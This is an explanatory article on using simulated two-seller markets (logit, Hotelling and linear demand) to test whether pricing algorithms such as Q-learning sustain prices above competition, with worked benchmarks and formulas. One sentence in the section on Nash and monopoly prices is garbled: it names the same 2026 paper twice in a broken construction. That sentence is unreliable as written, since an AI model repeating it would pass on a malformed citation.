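# Logit, Hotelling and linear duopoly models as test environments for pricing algorithms

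## How a simulated duopoly tests a pricing algorithm

A pricing algorithm is software that sets a seller's prices from data such as past sales, costs and competitors' prices. Hotels and airlines have used such programs for decades, and online shops and petrol stations now use them too. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, cite an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped to set prices for roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. Some newer programs learn by trial and error which prices earn the most. If competing sellers all use such programs, prices might settle above the competitive level without any agreement to raise them. Economists and computer scientists study this possibility, which they call "algorithmic collusion".

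Real markets provide little direct evidence of how pricing algorithms behave. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, and an outsider who sees a high price usually cannot tell whether it comes from high costs, strong demand or weak competition. Many researchers therefore simulate a duopoly, a market with two sellers. They have an algorithm set each seller's price, let the two algorithms interact for hundreds of thousands of rounds, and look at where prices end up.

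The simulation represents customers with a demand model, a formula that calculates each seller's sales from the two prices. Researchers nearly always use one of three textbook models. In the logit model, buyers choose between the two products and the outside good, which means buying from neither seller. The Hotelling model spreads buyers along a line between the sellers. In the linear model, a seller's sales fall at a constant rate as its price rises. The rest of the test is much the same with each model.

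### One simulated period

The linear model needs the least arithmetic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses a small market in which each unit costs 1 to make and a seller's sales equal 10, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price.

Suppose sellers A and B simultaneously post prices of 4 and 5. The formula gives A sales of 10 − 8 + 5 = 7 units and B sales of 10 − 10 + 4 = 4 units. A makes 3 on each unit and earns 21, while B makes 4 on each and earns 16. Each algorithm receives its own profit and, in most designs, a record of both prices. It then updates its estimate of the profit from the price it just charged and picks a price for the next period.

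The algorithm cannot see the demand formula or send messages to its rival, whose price is part of its data. Simulations differ in when sellers set their prices. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) had sellers reprice at random moments instead of together, and found that this made high prices less likely to emerge. The effect was strongest when the algorithms kept no record of past prices.

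One run proves little, since part of the algorithms' behaviour is random. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) therefore ran 1,000 simulations for each setting in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, the logit experiment on which most later ones build. They counted a run as settled once neither algorithm had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods in a row, and measured profits only after that.

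### The Nash price and the monopoly price

An experimenter needs two reference points to judge the final price. At the Nash price, neither seller can gain by changing its own price in a single round. In the small market above, the Nash price is 4. If B charges 4, A earns 16 at a price of 3, 18 at 4 and 16 at 5, so A does best to match B's price. Likewise, if A charges 4, B does best to match A's. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. When both charge the same price p, each earns (p − 1)(10 − p), which peaks at p = 5.5 with a profit of 20.25.

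The competitive price of 4 is a better baseline than the production cost of 1. The two products are not perfect substitutes, so a seller that raises its price a little keeps most of its customers, and ordinary competition alone leads both sellers to charge 4. Only the part of the price above 4 needs another explanation. The monopoly price shows how much room there was for an increase. A final price of 5 is two-thirds of the way from 4 to the monopoly price of 5.5, but it would be only a tenth of the way if the monopoly price were 14.

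Both benchmarks follow from the demand formula and the costs, so the experimenter can work them out on paper before any algorithm runs, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* does for *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026)

's two-seller logit market. Bichler and colleagues point out that researchers who work with field data usually lack the cost and demand figures for this.

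### Why sellers undercut once, and why repetition can stop them

Now restrict both sellers to two prices, 4 and 5. The table gives A's profit first and B's second.

| | B charges 4 | B charges 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 4 | 18, 18 | 21, 16 |
| A charges 5 | 16, 21 | 20, 20 |

If B charges 5, A earns 21 by charging 4 and 20 by charging 5. If B charges 4, A earns 18 by charging 4 and 16 by charging 5. A therefore prefers 4 whatever B does, and so does B whatever A does. In a single round, both charge 4 and earn 18 each, though they would earn 20 each if both charged 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each player's best choice leaves both worse off. *Learned Collusion* (2023) notes that the logit duopoly typically takes the same form once it is reduced to two prices.

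Repetition changes the calculation because today's price can affect what the rival charges tomorrow. Under a rule known as grim trigger, each seller charges 5 as long as both have always charged 5, and otherwise charges 4 forever. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a two-price model with linear demand. Suppose both sellers follow the rule and value a unit of profit in the next period at 0.9 units today, a weight called the discount factor, δ. Charging 5 forever is then worth 20 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.81 × 20 + … = 200. A seller that undercuts earns 21 once and 18 in every later period, which is worth only 21 + 0.9 × 180 = 183, so undercutting is less profitable.

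The general condition comes from the same comparison. Write π_C for the collusive profit, π_D for the profit from deviating while the rival keeps its price high, and π_N for the Nash profit. Holding the high price is worth π_C / (1 − δ), and undercutting is worth π_D + δπ_N / (1 − δ). Holding is at least as good when

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_N).

When the collusive price is the monopoly price, the right-hand side is the critical discount factor, which is the lowest weight on next-period profit at which the threat of a permanent return to the Nash price deters undercutting. The numerator is the immediate gain from undercutting, and the denominator is the drop in profit from the period of undercutting to each punishment period that follows. In the two-price market, the firms earn the most jointly when both charge 5, so the critical discount factor is (21 − 20) / (21 − 18) = 1/3.

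The weight needed to sustain a price depends on which prices are available. If a cheating seller can choose any price, its best reply to a rival at 5 is 4.25, which earns 21.125, and the weight needed to sustain 5 rises to 0.36. Sustaining the monopoly price of 5.5 requires a weight of about 0.53. The calculation is simpler with identical products. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) shows that a seller that undercuts slightly doubles its profit by taking the whole market but earns nothing in the price war that follows, so the threshold is 1/2.

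These thresholds are low. A discount factor of 1/2 corresponds to an interest rate of 100 percent per period, and software may reprice every day or every hour, so impatience alone will seldom rule out collusion. But meeting the condition shows only that high prices could last if both sellers already followed the right strategies. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory offers little guidance on whether an industry will arrive at such an arrangement, or at which one. Simulations are used to study these questions.

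### Q-learning

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each action in each situation. It appeals to economists largely because it has few settings and each has an economic interpretation. Bichler and colleagues find little evidence that firms widely use it for pricing.

In a duopoly the situation, or state, is usually the pair of prices from the previous period. With two possible prices there are four states and two actions, so the table has eight cells. After each period the algorithm revises one cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

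new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s is the old state, p the price charged, π the profit received and s′ the new state. The last term is the highest value in the table for the new state, over all prices p′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate. As before, δ is the discount factor.

In this example, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. Both sellers charged 5 last period, and in seller A's table the value of charging 5 again is 196 and the value of cutting to 4 is 190. A charges 4 anyway, as an experiment, while B stays at 5. A earns 21, and the new state is "A charged 4, B charged 5". In that state, A's table lists 180 for charging 4 and 178 for charging 5, because earlier cuts led to low prices. The term in brackets is therefore 21 + 0.9 × 180 = 183, and the original entry for cutting to 4 falls from 190 to 0.9 ×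 190 + 0.1 × 183 = 189.3.

So the estimate for undercutting fell, although undercutting had just earned the highest profit in the payoff table. If the other values did not change, ten such visits would lower the cell to about 185.4, and further visits would bring it closer to 183, the figure from the grim-trigger calculation. If δ were 0, the same cell would move towards 21 and the cell for holding the price towards 20, so the algorithm would learn to undercut. Nisan and Zerah (2026) attribute Q-learning's ability to keep prices high to this forward-looking term in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*. The term lowers the estimate for a price cut because the cut leads to a state with poor prospects.

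The other values keep changing, however. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning finds the best policy for a single decision-maker in a stable environment. In a duopoly the rival is learning too, so the 180 in the example may be out of date by the next visit. Calvano and colleagues stress that no general theorem guarantees that two such algorithms will reach stable strategies, let alone good ones, so researchers have to check afterwards whether they did.

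#### Exploration

The algorithm improves a cell only by visiting it, so it must sometimes explore by charging prices that do not currently look best. Under the usual rule, it picks a random price with probability ε and the best-looking price otherwise, with ε shrinking as e^(−βt), where t counts periods. With the β of 0.000004 that Calvano and colleagues used for most of their analysis, about 67 percent of choices are still random after 100,000 periods and under 2 percent after a million. Reducing exploration quickly leaves much of the table at its arbitrary starting values, but prolonging it makes it harder for each seller to learn because the other keeps charging random prices.

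#### The price grid

A table needs a finite list of prices, called the price grid. Calvano and colleagues computed the Nash and monopoly prices, extended the interval between them by a tenth of its length at each end, and placed 15 evenly spaced prices on it. The resulting table has 225 states and 3,375 cells.

The price grid affects the results because the exact Nash price may fall between two grid points. In that experiment, rounding it up would by itself produce about 12 percent of the profit increase from full collusion. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) avoids this problem by using a grid that includes the exact Nash and monopoly prices. The grid's range also matters because it is centred midway between these two prices. A seller that picks prices at random will therefore charge, on average, halfway between them, so measurements taken before exploration has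 faded mean little.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, held training at two million periods while refining the price grid from 15 prices to 200. The average price fell from 64 percent of the way between Nash and monopoly to 23 percent. A 200-price table has eight million cells, and two million periods of training can update at most a quarter of them. The lower average may therefore reflect too little training as much as the finer grid.

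### Profit gain and price gain

Scoring prices and profits against both the Nash and monopoly benchmarks makes them comparable across markets. Profit gain is realised profit minus Nash profit, divided by monopoly profit minus Nash profit. It is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. Price gain is the same ratio computed with prices. Papers use the term "collusion index" inconsistently. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use it for price gain, while Conjeaud and colleagues use it for profit gain.

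Price gain better reflects what buyers pay and profit gain what sellers earn, and the two can differ considerably. If both sellers in the small linear market charge 5, price gain is (5 − 4) / (5.5 − 4) = 0.67, but profit gain is (20 − 18) / (20.25 − 18) = 0.89, because profit hardly changes near its peak. If both charge 7, which is above the monopoly price of 5.5, each earns 18, the same as under competition. Profit gain is then 0, while price gain is 2.

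### High prices with and without collusion

Neither score shows why prices are high. A supracompetitive price is any price above the Nash price, whatever its cause. Collusion, as most economists define it, also requires strategies that keep the price up by rewarding high prices and punishing cuts. Calvano and colleagues insist on the distinction because a high price without such strategies may be a failure to optimise. A seller could then earn more by undercutting, and a firm would have reason to replace software that failed to do so.

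Such failures arise easily, for example when each seller in the linear market estimates demand from its own price and sales alone and the two prices happen to rise and fall together. A price increase of 1 then appears to reduce sales by one unit, because the rival's simultaneous increase restores one of the two units lost. The seller concludes that its sales equal 10 − p and charges the monopoly price of 5.5, although neither seller is threatening the other. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies pricing software of this type. Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes another route, "spontaneous coupling", in which Q-learning algorithms that are slow to discover the value of the competitive price develop linked errors in their estimates. These errors make joint high pricing look better than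 it is.

A seller that answers a rival's price cut with its own may be punishing the rival or just competing. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, distinguishes punishment that costs the punisher money from an ordinary competitive response. When a rival drops its price to 4 in the linear market, matching it is the most profitable reply. Dropping to 3 would earn 16 instead of 18, and a seller would accept that loss only to influence the rival's later prices. Dorner treats only this costly punishment as strong evidence of an attempt to collude. This standard is stricter than the one in the grim-trigger model, where a return to the Nash price is enough to count as punishment.

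Authors also disagree about the term "algorithmic collusion". *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses it for high prices alone, though it acknowledges recent work that warns against equating high prices with collusion. Researchers disagree about the findings as well. Calvano and colleagues concluded that their algorithms had learned genuine punishment, since a forced price cut set off a price war that made the cut unprofitable. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning often fails to meet the conditions for autonomous collusion that would pose a cartel risk in practice. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the price war but found that a seller could have raised its profit by 17.5 percent on average if it had planned its deviation well instead of cutting its price for one period.

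## Why these three demand models became the usual choice

Early simulations of learning sellers often had them choose how much to produce rather than what to charge. In this type of market, known as Cournot competition, every unit sells at one price, which falls as total output rises, so sellers can raise the price by producing less. Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, had Q-learning firms compete repeatedly in such a market. The firms generally learned to produce less than at the Nash equilibrium, but usually did not reach full collusion. Kimbrough and Murphy (2008), in *Learning to Collude Tacitly on Production Levels by Oligopolistic Agents*, also simulated sellers that set quantities.

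Waltman and Kaymak called the outcome collusion, even in settings without a punishment mechanism. Calvano and colleagues later questioned the label, pointing out that output fell even further when the algorithms had no memory and ignored future profits. Such algorithms cannot detect a deviation or take a future price war into account, so the low output may have been a failure to learn the best strategy. Calvano and colleagues still adopted Q-learning from Waltman and Kaymak, but applied it to a market in which sellers set prices, as pricing software does.

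Other early simulations used prices but had the sellers take turns setting them. Each seller kept its price for two periods and reacted only to its rival's current one. Calvano and colleagues objected that software can change a price very quickly, and that a seller that must hold its price for a while may find it easier to coordinate with its rival. Their sellers therefore set prices simultaneously and respond to both prices from the previous period. Some later work keeps the turn-taking, including Timo Klein's 2021 experiment with linear demand.

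### When the cheaper seller takes everything

A model in which sellers set prices simultaneously must also specify how buyers respond. The simplest assumption, which goes back to the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand in 1883, is that the products are identical and everyone buys the cheaper one. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) still uses a market of this kind. Its sellers have no production costs and choose whole-number prices from 0 to 6. The number of units sold is 6 minus the lower price. Buyers purchase them all from the cheaper seller, or the sellers split the sales if their prices are equal.

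If both sellers charge 3, each sells 1.5 units and earns 4.5. If one cuts its price to 2, it sells 4 units and earns 8, while the other earns nothing. In the small linear market of the previous section, cutting the price from 5 to 4 raised profit only from 20 to 21.

The all-or-nothing rule also complicates the competitive benchmark. If sellers could choose any price, they would undercut each other down to cost and earn nothing. On a grid of whole numbers, the market has two Nash prices, 0 and 1, because neither seller gains by moving away alone when both charge either price.

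Differentiated products remove the sudden jump in sales. Calvano and colleagues chose the logit model because economists had applied it widely in empirical work and it is flexible enough to fit many industries. They put a check with linear demand in an online appendix.

Logit is the most established of the three models, and Nisan and Zerah describe it as the standard benchmark of this literature. Linear demand is a common second choice. Klein used it, as did Hansen, Misra and Pai in a 2021 experiment. Hotelling demand is much rarer. The literature review in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* lists all-or-nothing, linear and logit demand as the standard variants and omits Hotelling.

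*AI pricing algorithms under platform competition* (Sanchez-Cartas and Katsamakas, 2024) uses a Hotelling line with a platform at each end, following a well-known model of platform competition. Each platform serves two groups at once, such as drivers and riders. Sanchez-Cartas and Katsamakas had already compared logit, Hotelling and linear demand in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Competition and Market Structures* (2022).

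### The case for simple markets and its weak points

Textbook demand models have several advantages, though each has limits. A researcher can calculate the Nash and monopoly prices, has few parameters to choose, and can vary how similar the products are. Sales respond gradually to price, and if many researchers use the same models, readers can compare results across papers.

Even in theory, the benchmarks do not always exist. Nisan and Zerah note that a logit market without an outside good has a Nash price but no finite monopoly price. If buyers must buy from one of the two sellers, the sellers can raise their prices together without losing a sale, so researchers cannot calculate a profit gain. A Hotelling market in which everyone buys has the same problem unless the researcher limits what buyers will pay.

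Knowing the benchmarks can also influence the test. Calvano and colleagues based their price grid on both benchmarks, which a real firm could not have done without knowing the demand formula. When they extended the grid down to just below cost, profit gain fell from 85 percent but stayed above 60 percent. The narrow grid therefore accounts for some of the high profit gain, but not most of it.

#### How few numbers matter

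A symmetric logit duopoly needs four numbers: the quality of the two products, the cost of making them, the quality of the outside good, and μ, which measures differentiation. Quality is in units of money, and a smaller μ means that buyers switch more readily to the cheaper product. In effect only one number matters. Buyers compare quality minus price across their options, and μ sets the scale on which they weigh the differences, so profit gain depends on the ratio

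(quality − cost − quality of the outside good) / μ.

With quality 2, cost 1, an outside good of quality 0 and μ = 0.25, the ratio of quality minus cost to μ is 4. A market with quality 3, cost 1 and μ = 0.5 has the same ratio, but all its margins over cost are twice as large. If the researcher builds the price grid and the starting table in the same way for both markets, a Q-learning seller ranks its prices the same way in each, and profit gain does not change.

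A market this simple is easy to specify but represents a narrow range of conditions. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed in a single baseline market. They also tested markets with more sellers, unequal costs and random demand, but mostly changed one feature at a time. They concede that the model remains highly stylised. They did not test lasting shocks to one firm's costs or demand. Such shocks would make it hard for a seller to tell whether its rival had cut its price to win customers or because its costs had fallen.

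*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* defends this simplicity by arguing that if algorithms do not keep prices high in a fixed and simple market, they are unlikely to do so where costs and demand keep changing. A check by Calvano and colleagues gives this argument some support, since profit gain fell from 85 percent to under 60 percent when one seller entered and left the market at random. But the argument applies only to negative results, because high prices in a simple market do not show that algorithms could sustain them in a complicated one.

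#### Smooth demand and differentiation

When demand changes gradually with price, researchers can find the Nash price with ordinary calculus. Tabular Q-learning does not use this property, as Calvano and colleagues acknowledge, because it updates only one cell of its table at a time.

High prices also do not depend on smooth demand. Calvano and colleagues ran their experiment with μ = 0 as well, where the products are perfect substitutes and the cheaper seller makes all the sales. Profit gain was still above 77 percent. For Q-learning, then, the better reason to avoid all-or-nothing demand is that it is unrealistic for differentiated goods, since there is no sign that it would reverse the result.

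Differentiation is worth varying because economic theory gives no clear prediction about its effect on collusion. When products are closer substitutes, a seller gains more by undercutting its rival, but the rival can also punish it more severely. Calvano and colleagues varied the differentiation parameter μ between 0 and 0.5 and found that profit gain was slightly lower for closer substitutes.

In the logit model, however, μ affects both differentiation and how readily buyers leave for the outside good. With an outside good of quality 0, halving μ has the same effect on profit gain as doubling the gap between quality and cost. In a Hotelling market where everyone buys, by contrast, differentiation depends on the mismatch cost, the amount by which buyers dislike a product that is far from their taste, and changing it does not affect total sales. But such a market has no outside good, so the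 monopoly price is again missing.

### One set of numbers, used again and again

The ratio of 4 comes from the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, where the Nash price is about 47 percent above cost and the monopoly price about 92 percent above cost. They offered the values as a starting point, not as estimates for a particular industry. Economists who study a real industry estimate quality and differentiation from sales data, so the wide empirical use of logit supports Calvano and colleagues' choice of formula but not their numbers. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* comes closer to a real industry with an additional experiment on a cereal market, using a richer model in which buyers differ in their tastes.

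Two papers from 2026 reuse the baseline for new purposes. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, pit pretrained sellers against unfamiliar opponents in a logit duopoly. The sellers use Q-learning, UCB (a method that favours prices it has seldom tried) or a language model. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, test a remedy that penalises a seller for making its price depend on whether its rival has just undercut. The table compares these markets with the undifferentiated one.

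| | Calvano and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Sivachandran and Paleja | Carissimo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | logit | logit | logit | cheaper seller takes all |
| Quality | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |
| Cost | 1 | 1 or 0.8 | 1 (listed as 0) | 0 |
| Number of prices | 15 | 15 or 4 | 15 | 7 |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | varies from 0 to 1 |

Researchers also reuse algorithm settings from earlier papers. Sivachandran and Paleja copy the learning rate and how quickly exploration declines. In their 2024 platform study, Sanchez-Cartas and Katsamakas say they took their learning settings from earlier papers to make comparison easier and had no further theoretical reason.

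#### What shared numbers make possible

Without the remedy, Sivachandran and Paleja's Q-learning sellers reached a profit gain of 88 percent, close to the 85 percent that Calvano and colleagues reported. This suggests that their simulation reproduces the earlier one, so a reader can attribute the later fall in prices to the remedy.

Familiar numbers also make mistakes easier to spot. Sivachandran and Paleja's appendix lists a production cost of zero, but under the remedy their sellers settled at about 1.473, which is the Nash price for a cost of 1. With no production cost, the Nash price would be about 0.50, so the zero is evidently an error in the description.

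Markets with the same label can still differ. Carissimo and colleagues write that their set-up follows Calvano and colleagues, among others, and economists call both markets a "Bertrand duopoly", but the demand rule, the cost and the price grid all differ. Two price grids can also differ when both have 15 prices. Unlike the grid of Calvano and colleagues, the one Luo and colleagues use includes the exact Nash price and stops at the monopoly price.

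#### The risk of studying one market

Luo and colleagues found direct evidence that parameter values affect the results. They compared ten types of Q-learning seller, which differed in their pretrained strategy and learning speed. They scored each type by its average profit against all ten, measured as a percentage of the way from Nash to monopoly profit. When they lowered both sellers' costs from 1 to 0.8, nine of the ten types scored lower, and the best score fell from 41 to 35 percent. The decline surprised them because lower costs leave more profit to be made from high prices. They attribute it to undercutting, which lower costs also make more attractive.

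This result is less surprising given the ratio. If μ is 0.25, a cost of 0.8 raises the ratio from 4 to 4.8, as would lowering μ to about 0.21. Calvano and colleagues had already found that profit gain falls slightly as μ falls. The two experiments differ too much in design for an exact comparison, but the effects they found are in the same direction.

Both changes are moderate. Calvano and colleagues' sellers kept most of their profit gain across the whole range of μ, so the study's main finding does not depend on a ratio of 4. However, this was shown only for the algorithm and learning settings they used. Researchers who test a new algorithm or remedy only at a ratio of 4 cannot tell whether its success depends on that ratio.

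Researchers testing Q-learning have little excuse for using only the familiar baseline, since Calvano and colleagues report that training takes only a few seconds of computing time per run. The baseline works well as a reference point if researchers also report results for several other ratios. These markets all still use the logit formula, however, so only a different demand model can show how much the formula itself matters.

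## Logit demand: buyers choose between two products or neither

The logit model starts with a single buyer who compares product A, product B and the outside good. The buyer's utility from a product, measured in money, is

u = a − p + με,

where a is the product's quality, p is its price and ε is a random taste term, different for each buyer and each option. The number μ sets how much these personal tastes count. The outside good has no price, so its utility is a₀ + με. The buyer takes whichever option has the highest utility.

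The taste term need not mean that people choose at random. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), psychologists had interpreted individual choice as inherently probabilistic. Daniel McFadden, who shared that year's Nobel prize in economics, assumed instead that each person knows what they want and only the analyst lacks the information. McFadden points out in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) that the two views lead to the same formula. Pricing simulations treat the probability of a purchase as the share of a large population that buys, so the two prices exactly determine each seller's sales.

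### From one buyer to market shares

Calculating the shares requires a distribution for the taste terms. In the logit model, the taste terms are independent across options and follow the Gumbel distribution, so each is below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). The symbol v denotes quality minus price, with v₀ = a₀ for the outside good.

Suppose a buyer's taste term for product A is x. Product B loses to A if its own taste term is below x + (v_A − v_B)/μ, which happens with probability exp(−e^(−x) × e^((v_B − v_A)/μ)). The outside good loses to A with a probability of the same form. Multiplying the two probabilities by the density of x, which is e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)), and integrating over all x gives A's share:

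s_A = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−K e^(−x)) dx = 1/K, where K = 1 + e^((v_B − v_A)/μ) + e^((v₀ − v_A)/μ).

Multiplying top and bottom by e^(v_A/μ) turns this into the usual formula:

s_A = e^((a_A − p_A)/μ) / [e^((a_A − p_A)/μ) + e^((a_B − p_B)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)].

Modelers use the Gumbel distribution mainly because it is convenient. McFadden reports that if the taste terms are independent and identically distributed, no other distribution produces this formula. A normal distribution would describe tastes just as plausibly, but with three or more options it leaves an integral with no simple solution.

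### What quality, the outside good and μ do

A seller with higher quality sells more at any price. In most simulations both products have the same quality, so they differ only in price. The outside good determines how many buyers leave the market when both prices rise.

The parameter μ determines how strongly buyers respond to price differences. If the two products have equal quality and A is cheaper by 0.10, A outsells B by a factor of e^(0.10/μ). With the usual μ of 0.25 the factor is about 1.5, and with a μ of 0.05 it is about 7.4. Some papers use 1/μ instead. Nisan and Zerah, for example, describe the same market with a price sensitivity of 1/0.25 = 4.

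As μ approaches 0, personal tastes stop mattering and all buyers choose the option with the highest quality minus price. If the products have equal quality, this is the all-or-nothing market of the previous section, where competition drives the price down to cost. Anderson (2005), in *Product Differentiation*, calls this result the Bertrand paradox.

### The Nash and monopoly margins

When seller A raises its price slightly, its share falls at the rate s(1 − s)/μ, where s is A's current share. A's profit is (p − c)s, with c the cost per unit. At the most profitable price, the gain from charging existing customers more equals the loss from customers who leave:

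s = (p − c) × s(1 − s)/μ, so p − c = μ/(1 − s).

This holds for both sellers at the Nash price. The margin rises with μ because buyers with strong tastes are harder to lure away. It also rises with the seller's share because a large seller collects a price increase from more existing customers.

The monopoly price takes both products into account. If both prices rise together, customers can escape only to the outside good. The combined share, 2s, then falls at the rate 2s × s₀/μ, where s₀ is the share of buyers who choose neither product. Balancing gain and loss as before gives

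p − c = μ/s₀.

Both results are cases of a rule that Sándor (2004) derives in *On Price Equilibrium with Multi-Product Firms*. A firm's margin equals μ divided by one minus its total share, however many products it sells. A firm with one product has a total share of s, so its margin is μ/(1 − s). A firm that owns both has a total share of 2s, so its margin is μ/(1 − 2s), which equals μ/s₀.

The outside good therefore affects the monopoly price much more than the Nash price. Without it, each seller would have half the market and the Nash price would be c + 2μ, while the monopoly price would have no upper limit. In the standard market, c + 2μ is 1.50, and the outside good lowers the Nash price only to 1.473. Raising the outside good's quality from 0 to 0.5 lowers the Nash price by 0.07, to 1.400, but lowers the monopoly price by 0.33, from 1.925 to 1.594. The quality an experimenter chooses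 for the outside good mainly determines how far collusion can raise prices above the Nash level.

### The standard market in numbers

The baseline market of Calvano and colleagues has quality 2, cost 1, an outside good of quality 0 and μ = 0.25. The margin formulas don't give the price directly, because the shares also depend on the price, but a candidate price is easy to check. If both sellers charge 1.473, quality minus price is 0.527. Dividing by 0.25 gives 2.108, and e^2.108 is about 8.23. Each seller's share is 8.23/(8.23 + 8.23 + 1) = 0.471, so the formula gives a margin of 0.25/(1 − 0.471) = 0.473, which equals the price minus the cost of 1.

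The same check works for the monopoly price. At 1.925, each product adds e^0.3 = 1.35 to the denominator, so the outside share is 1/3.70 = 0.270 and the margin is 0.25/0.270 = 0.925. The table also shows the most profitable price for undercutting a rival that charges the monopoly price. Profits are per potential buyer.

| | Seller's price | Seller's share | Rival's share | Outside share | Seller's profit |
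|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the Nash price | 1.473 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.057 | 0.223 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.270 | 0.337 |
| Best deviation, rival at 1.925 | 1.662 | 0.622 | 0.217 | 0.161 | 0.412 |

Collusion at the monopoly price raises each seller's profit by about half, but it also raises the share of buyers who buy nothing from 6 to 27 percent. A seller's most profitable deviation is a large price cut, to just below the midpoint between the competitive and monopoly prices. This cut leaves the rival with a profit of 0.201, less than under ordinary competition.

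With these profits the critical discount factor is

(0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) = 0.39.

Calvano and colleagues report that the threat of permanent Nash pricing deters sellers from undercutting the monopoly price if their discount factor is at least about 0.4. They set the actual discount factor at 0.95, so a much milder threat would be enough. Suppose both sellers respond to a price cut by charging the Nash price for one period and then return to the monopoly price. The seller that cut its price gains 0.074 at once and loses 0.115 in the next period, which is worth 0.109 today, so even this punishment makes undercutting unprofitable.

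#### How μ changes the incentive to collude

The next table varies μ and keeps everything else fixed.

| μ | Nash price | Monopoly price | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.100 | 1.893 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 1.799 | 2.187 | 0.44 |

Collusion is easiest to sustain at the middle value of μ. When μ is 0.05, a seller has a strong incentive to undercut the monopoly price because doing so raises its profit from 0.42 to 0.71, although its profit then falls to 0.05 at the Nash price. When μ is 0.50, undercutting adds only 0.03, but the punishment is also weak because sellers earn 0.30 at the Nash price and 0.34 at the monopoly price. As μ approaches 0, the critical discount factor approaches 1/2, its value for identical products.

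These differences are small compared with a discount factor of 0.95, so if an algorithm's prices change a lot with μ, the critical discount factor is unlikely to be the reason. More plausible explanations are how fast the algorithm learns and how clearly it distinguishes the profits from different prices.

### How the sellers respond to each other

Suppose both sellers charge the Nash price and one of them changes its price a little. The other's most profitable reply is to move its price in the same direction by s²/(1 − s) times as much, where s is each seller's share. With a share of 0.471 this multiplier is 0.42, so the most profitable reply to a cut of 0.10 is a cut of about 0.04.

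A slope below 1 means repeated best replies lead back to the Nash price of 1.473. If one seller charges the monopoly price of 1.925, the other's best reply is 1.66. The best reply to 1.66 is 1.55, and the best reply to that is 1.51. Two sellers that maximise only current profit will therefore leave the monopoly price quickly and then approach the Nash price in ever smaller steps.

The slope also helps identify punishment. A seller that starts at the Nash price and matches its rival's cut in full has cut its price by more than would maximize its current profit. This test does not work from a higher starting price, where a large cut may simply be the best reply.

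#### Where lost customers go

The diversion ratio is the share of a seller's lost customers who switch to its rival. In the logit model, customers who leave one option spread over the others in proportion to those options' shares, so when each seller has share s, the diversion ratio is s/(1 − s). At the Nash price it is 0.89. If seller A raises its price and loses 100 customers, 89 go to B and 11 buy nothing.

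This is why the monopoly price is so far above the Nash price. A firm selling one product counts all 100 departing customers as lost, but a firm that owned both products would still sell to 89 of them. As both prices rise, more buyers are close to buying neither product. At the monopoly price, only 57 of 100 departing customers would switch to the rival product, and raising both prices further would not increase combined profit.

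#### When costs rise for both sellers

If both sellers' unit cost rises slightly, the Nash price rises by about 0.91 times as much. Some buyers switch to the outside good as prices rise, and the sellers' smaller shares slightly reduce their margins. Without an outside good, the Nash price would be c + 2μ, so the sellers would pass on the whole increase.

At the monopoly price, pass-through equals the outside share, only 0.27. Prices are already so high that any increase drives many buyers out of the market. A cost rise of 0.10 therefore lifts the Nash price by about 0.09 and the monopoly price by about 0.03, which narrows the gap between them from 0.45 to 0.39. An experimenter who changes costs during a run has to recalculate both benchmarks, because the same price can give a lower price gain after the change.

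### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In the logit formula, the ratio of A's share to B's share is e^((v_A − v_B)/μ), which doesn't depend on any other option. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it can lead to absurd predictions.

McFadden illustrates the problem with a group that splits evenly between a bicycle and a pony. If a second bicycle that differs only in colour is added, people who wanted a pony should still want one, so the pony should keep half of the choices and each bicycle should get a quarter. The logit formula instead keeps the ratio between the pony and the first bicycle at one to one, and gives each of the three options a third.

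The logit model assumes that taste terms are independent, so every buyer draws a new taste term for each new product, even if it copies one already on sale. Suppose a third seller enters the standard market with an exact copy of A. In reality, A and the copy would compete for the same customers, which would push their prices towards the cost of 1. In the logit model, the entrant takes as many customers from B as from A, and all three sellers charge a Nash price of 1.370.

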